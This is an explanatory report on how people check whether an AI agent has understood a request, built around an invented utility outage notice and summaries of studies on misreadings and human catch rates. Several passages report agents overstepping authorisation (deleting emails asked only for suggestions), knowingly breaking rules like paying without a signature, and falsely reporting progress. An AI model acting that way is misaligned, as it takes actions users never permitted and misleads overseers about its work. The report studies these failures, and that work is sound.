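# How people check whether a language model has understood their request: when misreadings are caught and when they are missed

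## What is a person checking when they confirm a machine's reading of a request?

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces more text. Companies now connect these models to email, databases and command lines, so their output can send a message or change a record. An *agent* is a language model that uses such tools to carry out a task in several steps. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves out many details. The model's *interpretation* is what it takes the request to mean, including the details it fills in itself. *Validation* is a person's check that this interpretation matches what they meant.

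An invented example will serve from here on. On a Monday afternoon a manager at an electricity utility writes to an agent that can look up customers and send them text messages:

> Tell customers on the Northside line that power will be off Tuesday from 9 to 12 unless tonight's repair works.

The manager wants the agent to wait for the result of the repair. If the repair fails, every customer whom the Northside line supplies should hear that the power will be off tomorrow from nine in the morning until noon. If it works, nobody should hear anything. A dispatcher with a year in the job would probably get all of this, but very little of it is in the sentence, and an agent could go wrong in several ways:

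- It drops the condition and sends the notice at once.
- It moves the condition into the notice and sends that at once, so that customers learn of a power cut that may not happen. The grammar of the sentence allows this reading.
- It picks the wrong customers, for instance everyone with a Northside postal address, when the line also feeds some streets outside the district.
- It picks Tuesday of next week, since a person who meant the next day might have written "tomorrow".
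- It takes "9 to 12" as nine in the evening until midnight.

Each of these is a *misreading*, an interpretation that differs from what the person meant in a way that matters to the result. The broader term *assumption* covers any detail that the request left open and the system settled without asking. An agent that settles on nine in the morning has made an assumption too, but it is correct.

Recent research on agents describes similar slips. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests, includes scenarios in which an agent takes a request that is not yet final (a feasibility question, a request for a draft, a conditional statement) as permission to act. The dropped condition in the power-cut notice is an example of this. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) gives three examples from payments. In the first, a user asks to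 request $30 and the agent chooses the tool that sends money. In the second, the agent chooses the right tool but enters the wrong values, as with the wrong Tuesday. In the third, the user says only to "handle" some payment requests, and the agent pays the overdue ones when it should have shown the list and asked.

### From words to effect

Several steps separate the manager's intention from a buzzing phone. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain from an intended task to a message, then to the task the receiver reconstructs from it, and finally to the receiver's action. The chain was meant for one model passing work to another, but it fits a person and an agent equally well. With an agent, it helps to split the receiver's action in two. The agent first turns its interpretation into a plan or a command, such as a database query followed by a scheduled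 message, and other software then runs the command and produces an effect.

The interpretation is hard to check because nobody can see it directly. The manager can see the words, can see the command if the system displays it, and will eventually learn of the effect. But the manager has to infer how the agent interpreted the words from something the agent produces.

A person can make that inference before, during or after the action. Beforehand, the agent may offer a *restatement*, a plain-language account of what it understood or is about to do. It may ask a *clarifying question* when the request has more than one plausible meaning, or show an *approval prompt*, which requests a yes or no before a particular action. Pilots and nurses use an older method, the *read-back*, in which the receiver of an instruction repeats it so that the sender can correct it. During the work, the manager can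 watch the steps and stop the agent if it has fetched 4,100 customers for a line that supplies 900. Afterwards, the manager can read the sent messages and repair the damage. Later checks give better evidence, since a sent message leaves less to guess at than a plan does, but misreadings also become harder to correct because a text message can't be unsent.

Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, distinguished eight states that a system can be in with respect to a command: not attending, attending, receiving, recognising the input as well formed, interpreting it, mapping it onto a command, acting, and reporting. Feedback at every state would be tedious, so she proposed that the system report trouble at the first state it fails to complete. For risky commands, it should also give positive evidence of understanding just before the state at which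 the risk arises. For example, if a speech system recognises "read" as "delete", it should ask the user to confirm the command before it changes the mailbox.

### Three kinds of fault

A misreading is only one possible cause of a wrong result. An agent may also read a request correctly and carry it out badly, or state something false. Suppose the agent correctly understands that the request refers to the Northside line's customers, and issues a command naming a file called "Northside line". If the command lacks quotation marks, the software that runs it may split the name at the space and look for a file called "Northside". An error message appears if no such file exists, but if there is one that lists the whole district's customers, the notice goes to the wrong people with no sign of a problem.

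*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) studies such changes, which occur as a command passes from program to program. The paper calls a change loud when the result returned to the agent carries an error flag or message, and silent when it does not. It treats the command as issued as the intent and does not consider the user's goal. This isolates execution faults, but a misreading that is executed faithfully passes the test. In this report, a *silent error* is one that produces no warning, failed test or visibly odd result for anybody, and a misreading can easily be one.

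False statements of fact are a separate kind of error. The agent might report that the repair had failed without having looked at the repair log, or tell the manager that 900 messages had gone out when none had. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents working with business software, puts such statements in their own class. The class covers names, identifiers and times that an agent invents and asserts as true, and claims to have done things that do not appear in the record of its actions. The benchmark counts guesses made without checking separately, as assumption errors.

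It helps to keep the faults apart because they need different checks. Anyone with access, including another program, can check the repair log to see whether the repair failed and a delivery record to see whether the messages went out. But only the manager knows which Tuesday the manager meant. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, makes the same distinction between whether the robot understood the user and whether its actions had the intended effects. Quartey points out that a plan can satisfy its specification even when the specification misstates the instruction. Similarly, an automatic test that every selected customer received the notice would pass even if the agent had selected the wrong customers.

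A good result also doesn't prove that the model read the request correctly. Yang and colleagues tested the two separately, using 6,629 short factual questions and five downloadable models. In one set of runs, each model chose which of two closely related tasks the question was asking for, or "none of these". In another run, it answered the question. Across the 33,145 pairings of question and model, the model chose the task correctly but failed the answer in 56.4% of cases, and made the wrong choice but gave an answer that passed in 1.4%. That 1.4% made up 32% of all the misreadings, and a score based on answers alone would have counted them as successes.

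The figure needs care because the runs were separate, so a model could choose the wrong option in the first and still read the question properly in the second. Yang and colleagues also attribute most of the worst model's excess to a tendency to choose whichever option came last. The possibility of a correct result from a misread request is still familiar. Suppose the agent drops the manager's condition and sends the notice on Monday afternoon, and the repair then fails. Every customer has received a correct warning, so the manager has no reason to suspect anything and gives the next conditional request to the same agent.

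### What counts as evidence of being understood

People face the same difficulty with one another, since they can't inspect a listener's understanding either. In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) used a large collection of recorded British conversations to study how people deal with this. They start from the idea that uttering a sentence does not by itself add anything to what two people share. A contribution takes two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance, and in the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it. The contribution is complete when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Psychologists call this process *grounding*, and the shared knowledge it builds up *common ground*.

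In one example, a man asks how much time Norman gets off. His partner says "pardon", hears the question again, and replies that it is only Friday and Monday. The reply answers the question and shows which question the partner heard. If he had answered "about six hundred pounds a month", the first man would have known at once that his partner had misunderstood the question.

Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that people ordinarily look for positive evidence of understanding. If people assumed success whenever they saw no sign of trouble, they would often accept things with little justification. How much evidence they want depends on what is at stake. Callers to British directory enquiries, who needed every digit right, repeated the number back over 70% of the time.

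Clark and Schaefer list five main types of evidence, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. All five have counterparts in an agent's behaviour, though their value as evidence changes.

| Evidence, weakest first | What an agent might produce | What it leaves open in the power-cut request |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | A moving progress indicator | Everything |
| A relevant next step | A draft of the notice | Who will receive it, and when it will go out |
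| Acknowledgement | "Got it, I'll let them know." | Everything |
| Demonstration of what was understood | "If tonight's repair fails, I will text the 900 customers the line supplies that power is off tomorrow, 9 a.m. to noon." | Whether the command will match the description |
| Verbatim display | "Tuesday from 9 to 12" | Which Tuesday, and morning or evening |

Verbatim repetition ranks as the strongest evidence of understanding between people, but it is much weaker evidence when it comes from an agent. It works for a telephone number because the risk is mishearing, and correct digits need no interpretation. An agent receives typed words intact, so the risk is that it misinterprets them, and an exact echo doesn't show how it interpreted them.

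A model's acknowledgement is also weaker evidence of understanding than a person's, because a person who says "right" has usually passed up a chance to ask. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises work by Shaikh and colleagues, who found that language models do far less than people to establish understanding and tend to carry on as if it already existed. An "OK" from a model is therefore little evidence for the manager, though it may still be reassuring. For this reason, *Is That Clear?* separates feeling understood from receiving a correct answer.

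*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a listener can give many outward signs of checking its understanding and still choose wrongly. In the experiment, one partner described twelve baskets in order by text chat, and the other had to pick them out of sixteen. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets. The 89 pairs covered every combination of people and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was run with its reasoning switched off. Pairs of people began at 80% accuracy and finished above 90%, and the listener usually said no more than "ok" or "got it". The model, as listener, repeated whole descriptions back and asked for confirmation whether or not there was any doubt. When a person described and the model chose, pairs used more words and turns than any other combination, started out the least accurate, and did not improve.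 In some exchanges between two copies of the model, the listener asked a question, received a correction, and still picked the wrong basket.

Baskets without ordinary names are hard to tell apart, so some of these errors may come from how the model processes pictures. Stronger models, or the same one with reasoning switched on, might well do better. Still, the transcripts contain plenty that people would accept from each other as evidence of understanding, and it did not reliably accompany the right choice.

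In an example from Brennan's chapter, a man named Don types a command to copy a report into a directory called "public", then copies a budget there too. He has forgotten to create the directory, so the first command creates a file called "public" containing the report, and the second overwrites that file with the budget. The computer returns only the usual prompt each time, because both commands are valid and there is no error to report. Brennan concludes that users need evidence about commands that succeed as well as those that fail, because only the user can tell when a valid command has done something they didn't want. A message asking whether to overwrite the file "public" would have given Don two clues, the words "overwrite" and "file".

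Don's case suggests a working test for any confirmation from a machine, whether it would have looked different if the system had misread the request. The bare prompt and "Got it" both fail this test. A line giving the date, the hours, the number of recipients and the condition for sending would have been different under every misreading listed above, if it describes what the agent will actually do.

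### Judging the check, and the limits of testing in advance

Whether such a line helps depends on the person who reads it. The *catch rate* is the share of misreadings that the person checking notices and stops or corrects. If an agent misreads ten of the manager's requests in a year and the manager stops seven, the catch rate is seven in ten. The person checking can also make a *false rejection*, which means turning down a correct interpretation or changing it for the worse. For example, the agent correctly proposes to hold the notice until the repair crew reports, but the manager, in a hurry, takes this for a delay and orders the notice sent at once. Both measures are necessary because a manager who rejected every interpretation would have a perfect catch rate but get no use from the agent.

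A utility may not be able to avoid all this by testing the model thoroughly before anyone relies on it. Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue in *Contextual Evaluation of AI* that advance tests of systems built on language models can reveal problems but cannot justify confidence in later use. The range of possible inputs and outputs is too large for any set of test cases to cover, and what counts as correct depends heavily on the particular user's context and goals. Their examples are summaries and lists of ideas, where taste and purpose matter more than in a notice about a power cut, but the second reason still applies to the notice. Two managers could send the identical sentence, one wanting the notice held and the other wanting it sent now with the condition in the text, so no single interpretation in an answer key would be right for both.

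Quartey notes that a high success rate does not establish that a robot kept to every constraint in a particular run. Similarly, a test might show that an agent reads 98 outage requests in 100 correctly. That would help the utility decide whether to use the agent at all, but the manager still would not know whether it had read Monday's request correctly.

Doshi-Velez and Glassman make an exception for narrow, repetitive uses, such as summaries of clinical notes for one hospital department, where enough testing and redesign could earn trust. Outage notices might qualify if the utility replaced the free-form request with a form that had boxes for the line, date, hours and condition for sending. If an agent filled in the form from the manager's sentence, somebody would still have to check its entries.

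## How do language models misread requests?

An agent could fill in any box of such a form wrongly. Researchers have no standard list of the ways models misread requests, so the working list below gives six kinds of misreading, each with an example from the power-cut request.

| Kind of misreading | Example |
|---|---|
| A gap filled with a plausible default | The request doesn't say when to send the notice. The agent learns at 2 a.m. that the repair has failed and texts everybody at once, when the manager would have waited until morning. |
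| A dropped condition or exception | The agent sends the notice on Monday afternoon without waiting for the repair. |
| A wrong referent (the thing that a word or phrase points to) | Two crews are out that night, and the agent takes "tonight's repair" to mean the other crew's job. |
| A wrong scope | The agent texts the right customers and also posts the notice on the utility's website. |
| A wrong value | The notice says nine in the evening until midnight. |
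| An earlier constraint forgotten | Last week the manager told the agent never to text customers who have medical equipment at home, because a colleague phones them. The agent texts them. |

These kinds of misreading overlap. For example, an agent that picks the wrong Tuesday has entered a wrong value by filling a gap in the request. *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing information from task descriptions to see how agents handle the gaps, sorts cases by what the request lacks: a goal, a constraint, an input or some context. That suits a researcher who is editing requests. The list above sorts misreadings by what the agent made of the request, because that is what someone checking its work sees.

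### What developers complain about

The fullest evidence from real work comes from programmers. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 software projects. Most of the logs were chat histories that developers had published alongside their code. The rest came from developers who had agreed to public logging of their command-line sessions.

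A log doesn't record what a developer meant, so Tang and colleagues counted only breakdowns that the developer corrected or objected to in the chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each full session and listed these episodes, quoting the chat as evidence. It then checked the list and discarded episodes that the quotations did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode by symptom and cause, sometimes assigning more than one of either.

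Developers objected most often because the agent had broken a constraint they had stated (38.33% of episodes). Misread intent came second, at 26.95%, ahead of false reports of progress (22.58%) and faulty code (17.82%). In 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes, the cause was labeled as an underspecified request, where the developer had left something important open and the agent had made a plausible but unwanted choice. These were about 1,900 episodes, or 12% of the total.

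In one case, a developer asked whether a page of trending memes could have pagination. The agent agreed and built infinite scroll, in which more items load as the reader moves down the page. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that this wasn't necessary. Infinite scroll is a reasonable way to break up a long list, and the exchange contains no error message. The developer discovered the misreading by looking for a way to turn the page and not finding one.

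The 26.95% is a share of complaints, not of everything developers typed. It probably also leaves out some misreadings, because an agent that overlooks a stated condition would count as breaking a constraint, a category that also includes instructions the agent understood but failed to follow. The 44.10% is a rough figure because the labels for causes are less reliable than those for symptoms. On a sample of 100 episodes, two experts gave the same cause only 65% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched their agreed answer 72% of the time.

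Tang and colleagues' data leave out misreadings that nobody noticed and those that developers quietly fixed in their own editor. The researchers acknowledge this limit, and because of it their study can't show what share of misreadings developers catch. The missed misreadings may also differ in kind from the caught ones. A developer sees at once that a page has no "next" button, but might not notice for months that an agent chose the wrong rule for archiving old records.

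### Gaps in the request, and gaps in the intention

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* defines a request as underspecified when its words and the available context do not single out one course of action. The same request can therefore be complete in one setting and underspecified in another. For example, "the Northside line" is enough at a utility with only one such line.

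An unclear goal is easier to notice than an unclear constraint. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares how agents perform on full task descriptions and on versions with one part missing or ambiguous. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because many stopped to ask for information. When a constraint was unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that complied with the constraint fell by 73.0 points. Some of that fall is inevitable, since an agent can't reliably respect a constraint that nobody has mentioned. The work looks finished whether or not it complies, which makes violations hard for the person checking to notice.

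Sometimes the person has not decided what they want. The *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) illustrates this with an invented manager who asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account before Friday. The colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this isn't what was needed, but can't say what was. The request becomes a call to the client, then a short summary for a meeting. The manager had no settled intention, so better wording would not have helped, and there was nothing to validate the colleague's interpretation against. A draft or a question from the agent may still help the manager decide.

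### Which one, and how much?

Vague names cause many errors in operational work. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 69 everyday software operations tasks, such as deleting old files, silencing an alert or undoing a release. Each task's instruction had 32 versions. Some named the target exactly, while others used phrases like "the old one" or "the stale config" that fitted several candidates. The simulated system stayed the same throughout, so any change in the agents' behaviour came from the wording.

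Five combinations of model and agent software ran all 2,208 instructions. In runs where the agent acted, it changed a wrong object 9.6% of the time when the instruction named the target exactly and 75.1% of the time when the name was vaguest. Vagueness about the action raised the rate less, from 31.9% to 50.4%. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would spread to a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

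The 75.1% reflects how readily the models guess more than how well they read, because the vaguest instructions did not contain the answer and a careful person would have had to ask. Ji and colleagues also turned off all human confirmation. Some of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger ones may guess less.

In the same experiment, agents also exceeded the necessary scope. They did so in at most 38% of runs when the task concerned a self-contained object, such as a single stored file, but in 60% and 77% of runs on two kinds of shared systems, which direct traffic or set capacity for many services. Changing a setting for one service on these systems also affects the others.

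*HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of mistakes that agents make without any attacker involved, gives more everyday examples. A user asks an agent to send meeting notes to Alice, and the agent also sends them to an external client. Another user asks for an old draft to be deleted, and the agent deletes the final proposal as well. In both cases the agent did what the user asked, so a user who checks only that Alice has the notes or that the old draft is gone will find nothing wrong.

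### Values, categories and negation

A study of medical records suggests that models copy values more reliably than they interpret descriptions. Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, took 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis from a Canadian clinic and had three language models transfer the contents to a form with 185 fields. A research assistant did the same job by hand. The best of the models, gpt-oss-20b, got 86.02% of the fields right overall, against 98.40% for the assistant. Its results varied by type of field:

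| Type of field | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|
| Dates | 97.3% |
| Numbers | 92.7% |
| Free text | 80.0% |
| Categories | 77.3% |

The model had trouble with negated findings and with matching a doctor's term to the form's list of categories. It seldom misunderstood the medicine and mostly broke the rules of the form. For instance, it read a three-part measurement correctly but didn't split it across the three fields provided. Software can find an unsplit measurement or a badly formatted date, but it is much less likely to detect that a model has put "present" where the report means "absent", because both are valid entries. When Li and colleagues told the model which seven fields mattered most, its mean accuracy rose from 87.0% to 88.8%, a small gain compared with the variation between reports.

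The comparison has several weaknesses. All three models were small enough to run on one personal computer, which kept patients' records private but excluded the most capable systems. The form had only two date fields, so the figure for dates is based on about a hundred values. Free text had to match the reference answer almost word for word, so some free-text errors may be harmless differences in phrasing.

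The task was also to read reports, which stated the dates and measurements. Requests are harder in one respect, because the reader has to work out which day "Tuesday" means. The manager's "unless" may be risky for the same reason as the negated findings, since one word reverses what should happen.

### Questions and remarks taken as instructions

In all six kinds of misreading, the person was asking for something to be done, but models also misjudge whether a person is asking for that. In another episode that Tang and colleagues describe, a developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was showing in landscape. The agent took this as a complaint, changed the shape of the slides and said it had fixed the problem. The developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape and had only been asking for an explanation.

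In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) found similar confusions in transcripts of speech. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 twelve interviews, each about an hour long, in which staff at the cybersecurity company eSentire described their work, and asked it to list every explicit request for automation. At its best setting, the model found all of them, but 27% of the items it listed were not requests.

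In one case a speaker remarked that a formerly manual process "is now automated, right?", and the model recorded a wish to have the process automated. The speaker was checking a fact, but the "right?" apparently led the model to treat it as unsettled. Such requests for confirmation accounted for 17% of the false items, and plain descriptions of existing automation for another 17%. The other 66% came from mentions of manual work, although the prompt had told the model not to infer a request from these alone. The best setting produced 22 items, of which about six were false, so 17% would be a single case. The study shows that a "right?" can mislead a model, but the sample is too small to show how often this happens.

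### Constraints lost in a long session

An agent can also read a request correctly and lose part of it later. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. When a long session approaches that limit, the software running it usually has a model summarise the work so far, then replaces the original text with the summary. Engineers call this *compaction*. The summary tends to keep the goal and the next steps but often omits instructions about how to do the work.

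Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added, "Don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. It then received a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete, and in 30 of the sessions it deleted emails. The summary had left out the instruction to wait in 28 of those 30. The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in only two of those.

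Across a wider set of conversations and summarising methods, summaries kept an average of 17% of such constraints. The share kept depended on the constraint's position and the length of the text. For one set of conversations, summaries kept about 90% when the text was a tenth as long. Wang and colleagues raised the share above 90% in all three of their main settings by having a separate program collect the constraints and attach them to the summary.

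Most of those tests used small or freely downloadable models, but stronger ones lose constraints as well. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming tasks. One set of tasks came with three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one of the three on average, and by the tenth about two were missing. In logs of real sessions, compaction lost instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover much of what it was asked to build by looking at its own files, but an instruction like "don't touch that" may exist only in the conversation.

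Tang and colleagues attribute only 4.30% of their episodes to lost context. Their sessions were often short, with developers sending a median of three to five messages to the most common agents, so many may have ended before any compaction. Context is more likely to be lost in longer jobs. A manager who confirmed at the start of the week that the agent understood the task would have no reason to suspect that its understanding had since changed.

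### A second reader

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, and each one has to interpret the instructions it receives. Suppose the first agent understands the power-cut request and writes to a second one that handles text messages: "Send the outage notice to Northside customers, Tuesday 9 to 12." This message omits the condition in the original request, so customers receive a notice they shouldn't, even if the manager approved an accurate restatement from the first agent.

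Yang and colleagues give the example of a medical system in which one model tells another to "prioritise urgent cases". The second model might rank patients by the severity of their symptoms or by how soon they need treatment. In a test of five models that separated reading a question from answering it, they found that the rate of misreading depended heavily on the receiving model. The best misread the same messages 1.7% of the time and the worst 10.7%. The gap was still wide after they allowed for the order in which the options appeared.

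On 1,579 further questions, rewrites aimed at features that had led to misreadings lowered the misreading rate from 4.16% to 2.31%, while general rewrites lowered it only to 3.85%. Nearly all the successful rewrites kept the question and added a line stating the expected output, such as "Give the name of the Italian fashion designer." These were factual questions in a fixed format, so the percentages can't be applied to operational work. They do show that a model can misread a request even when the intention behind it is clear, and a check made before the last transfer can't catch a misreading that happens during it.

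### Misreading and overstepping

An agent may also do something its user never authorised without having misread the request. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user called Emily who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. It may have misread "suggest" as permission to act, or it may have understood her and overstepped by acting anyway, and Emily can't tell which from her inbox.

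Zhang and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill measured how often agents go beyond their instructions, whatever the cause. They collected 44 documented cases and expanded them into 286 tasks. They ran four models on every task, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software. Agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations of model, reasoning effort and software. More reasoning made no overall difference. The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when it didn't, though consulting the user may not be what lowered it.

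The 19.2% doesn't measure how often models misread requests, because only some of the tasks included a phrase with two meanings or an instruction with no clear stopping point. In others the permitted route was merely inconvenient, and 118 of the 286 tasks contained text planted by an attacker. The figure also isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues gave every task an opportunity to overstep, modelled on a known case.

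Reviewers who can see everything an agent did may still disagree about what it was authorised to do. In one task, the agent was asked to send a booking agent the dates of a performer's shows. It also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer considered the extra details unauthorised, while the model that graded the runs considered them ordinary context.

In other cases, there is little doubt that the agent understood. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that lacked a required signature. When agents broke rules set out in internal documents, they had almost always seen the rule first, and in most of a sample of these cases they had written it down in their reasoning before acting. Such an agent could restate the request and the rule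 correctly to the manager, then break the rule anyway. Better validation won't prevent this, because the agent has already interpreted the request correctly. A payment system that refuses to release money without the required signature would prevent the improper payment.

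## Which misreadings do people catch, and which do they miss?

A log of complaints holds only the misreadings that somebody noticed. To measure the rest, researchers plant errors in a machine's work, ask people to check it, and count the errors they miss. The checkers are mostly programmers and doctors, and many of the planted errors are plain mistakes of fact or code. The checkers also work from a specification or a patient's message written by someone else, whereas the utility manager wrote the request and knows what it meant. The catch rates therefore apply only roughly to misreadings.

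### Code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew at least basic Python build six small functions with a coding agent, each from a written brief. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it had an obvious fault, which failed an automatic check and triggered a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which passed the check but broke a less apparent requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants could reread the brief, read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions stated that the check covered only basic functionality.

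Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, a catch rate of 39%. They could not hand in a function until the check passed, so an obvious fault was hard to overlook, but nothing made them search for a silent one. The catch rate varied widely between the six defects:

| Silent defect | Caught | Mean confidence (out of 5) | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds ignored instead of subtracted from a member's bill | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |
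| "HIIT" and "hiit" treated as different class labels | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Waiting list keeps a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Machine status taken from the first-listed reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Member who attends two classes missing from one of the rosters | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Back-to-back classes merged into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |

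Because people caught some defects much more often than others, the 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. People may have caught the refund defect most often because most of them know what a refund should do to a bill. The merged classes came from a single character, a "less than or equal to" sign where the code needed "less than", and the error appeared only when one class ended exactly when another began.

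Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who delegate work to AI agents every day were not measurably better at catching the agents' errors than people who rarely do.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether seeing an obvious fault makes people more likely to catch a silent defect later. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and different tasks fell in different positions, so the researchers call the result suggestive. Across all task orders, participants caught about four in ten silent defects, whether or not they had already seen an obvious fault in that round. If the effect is real, one correct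 task is enough to make people less careful again after a fault, which would matter a lot for anyone who approves an agent's actions one after another.

### Confidence is a poor guide

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their function met every requirement. They gave a rating of four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 silent defects they missed (79%), so asking them to report only work they felt unsure about would have revealed at most nine of the misses. Average confidence was only slightly lower for missed defects than for caught ones, at 4.12 against 4.30 in the first round of three tasks and 3.94 against 4.22 in the second. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three functions had performed, but their confidence did not match their success measurably better afterwards.

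People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with their own usual ratings. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. However, they gave these ratings after the work, and finding a defect may itself make a person feel thorough.

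The time people spent is also hard to interpret. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Tasks that took longer also didn't always have higher catch rates. The refund task was the quickest of the six and had the highest catch rate, while nearly everyone missed the merged classes in a task that took well over the average time.

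An observer would also have had trouble telling good checking from bad. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the two groups.

### Doctors and drafted replies

A simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 found a similar gap between trust and performance among doctors. Two summaries for clinicians give its main results, Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

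- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and on average a doctor missed the errors in about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of doctors sent the faulty draft unedited. One doctor corrected all four faulty drafts. Yet Medical Economics reports that 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

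The last two errors on the list are close to misreadings. In both, the patient or parent described symptoms that called for urgent care, and the draft answered a milder complaint. The reply about stomach viruses reads well by itself, so a doctor has to check it against the parent's message to see the error. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged it.

The study was small, with twenty doctors and four errors, and the doctors knew that no patient would receive their replies. The simulation also gave every draft a chance to be sent, whereas clinicians in live use leave most drafts unused, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). In three of the live trials it reviewed, clinicians initially used between 12% and 20% of the drafts, though the share in one later rose to 36%. Errors in unused drafts do no harm, but the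 drafts that clinicians do use are presumably those that look right, as the stomach-bug reply did to 15 doctors.

### What signing a note removes

Reviews of AI note-taking sometimes cite a much more encouraging figure. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, write that human review cuts clinically significant errors in machine-made notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The numbers come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents*, who studied 217 notes that doctors at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Speech-recognition software transcribed the dictation, and no language model drafted the notes.

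Professional transcriptionists first corrected the text against the recording, which lowered the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 14.7%. The doctors then reviewed and signed the notes, which lowered it to 7.8%. The number of these errors fell from 468 to 41 after the transcriptionists' corrections and to 21 after the doctors' review. Most of the improvement came from specialists whose whole job was to compare the text with its source. Doctors who sign AI-drafted notes usually have no such specialist checking the text first, so the fairer comparison is with the doctors' review alone, which removed about half of the remaining errors.

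One surviving error closely resembles the utility agent's dropped condition. A doctor dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed for pain. The software lost "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The signed note has the patient taking an opioid every four hours whether or not they need it, and it reads as a complete sentence, with no sign that a phrase is missing.

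AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note, give the signing doctor different errors to find. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3% had at least one error that held up under adversarial review by AI models, with clinicians checking samples of the results. Two products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one consultation, two products recorded as delivered a treatment that the clinician had explicitly retracted. The error rate depends on what a reviewer counts as an error, and stricter and looser standards gave figures from 28% to 97% on samples of the same notes. No doctor had reviewed the notes for signature, so the study measures the errors a doctor would need to catch, not how many a doctor would catch.

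### Are omissions harder to see?

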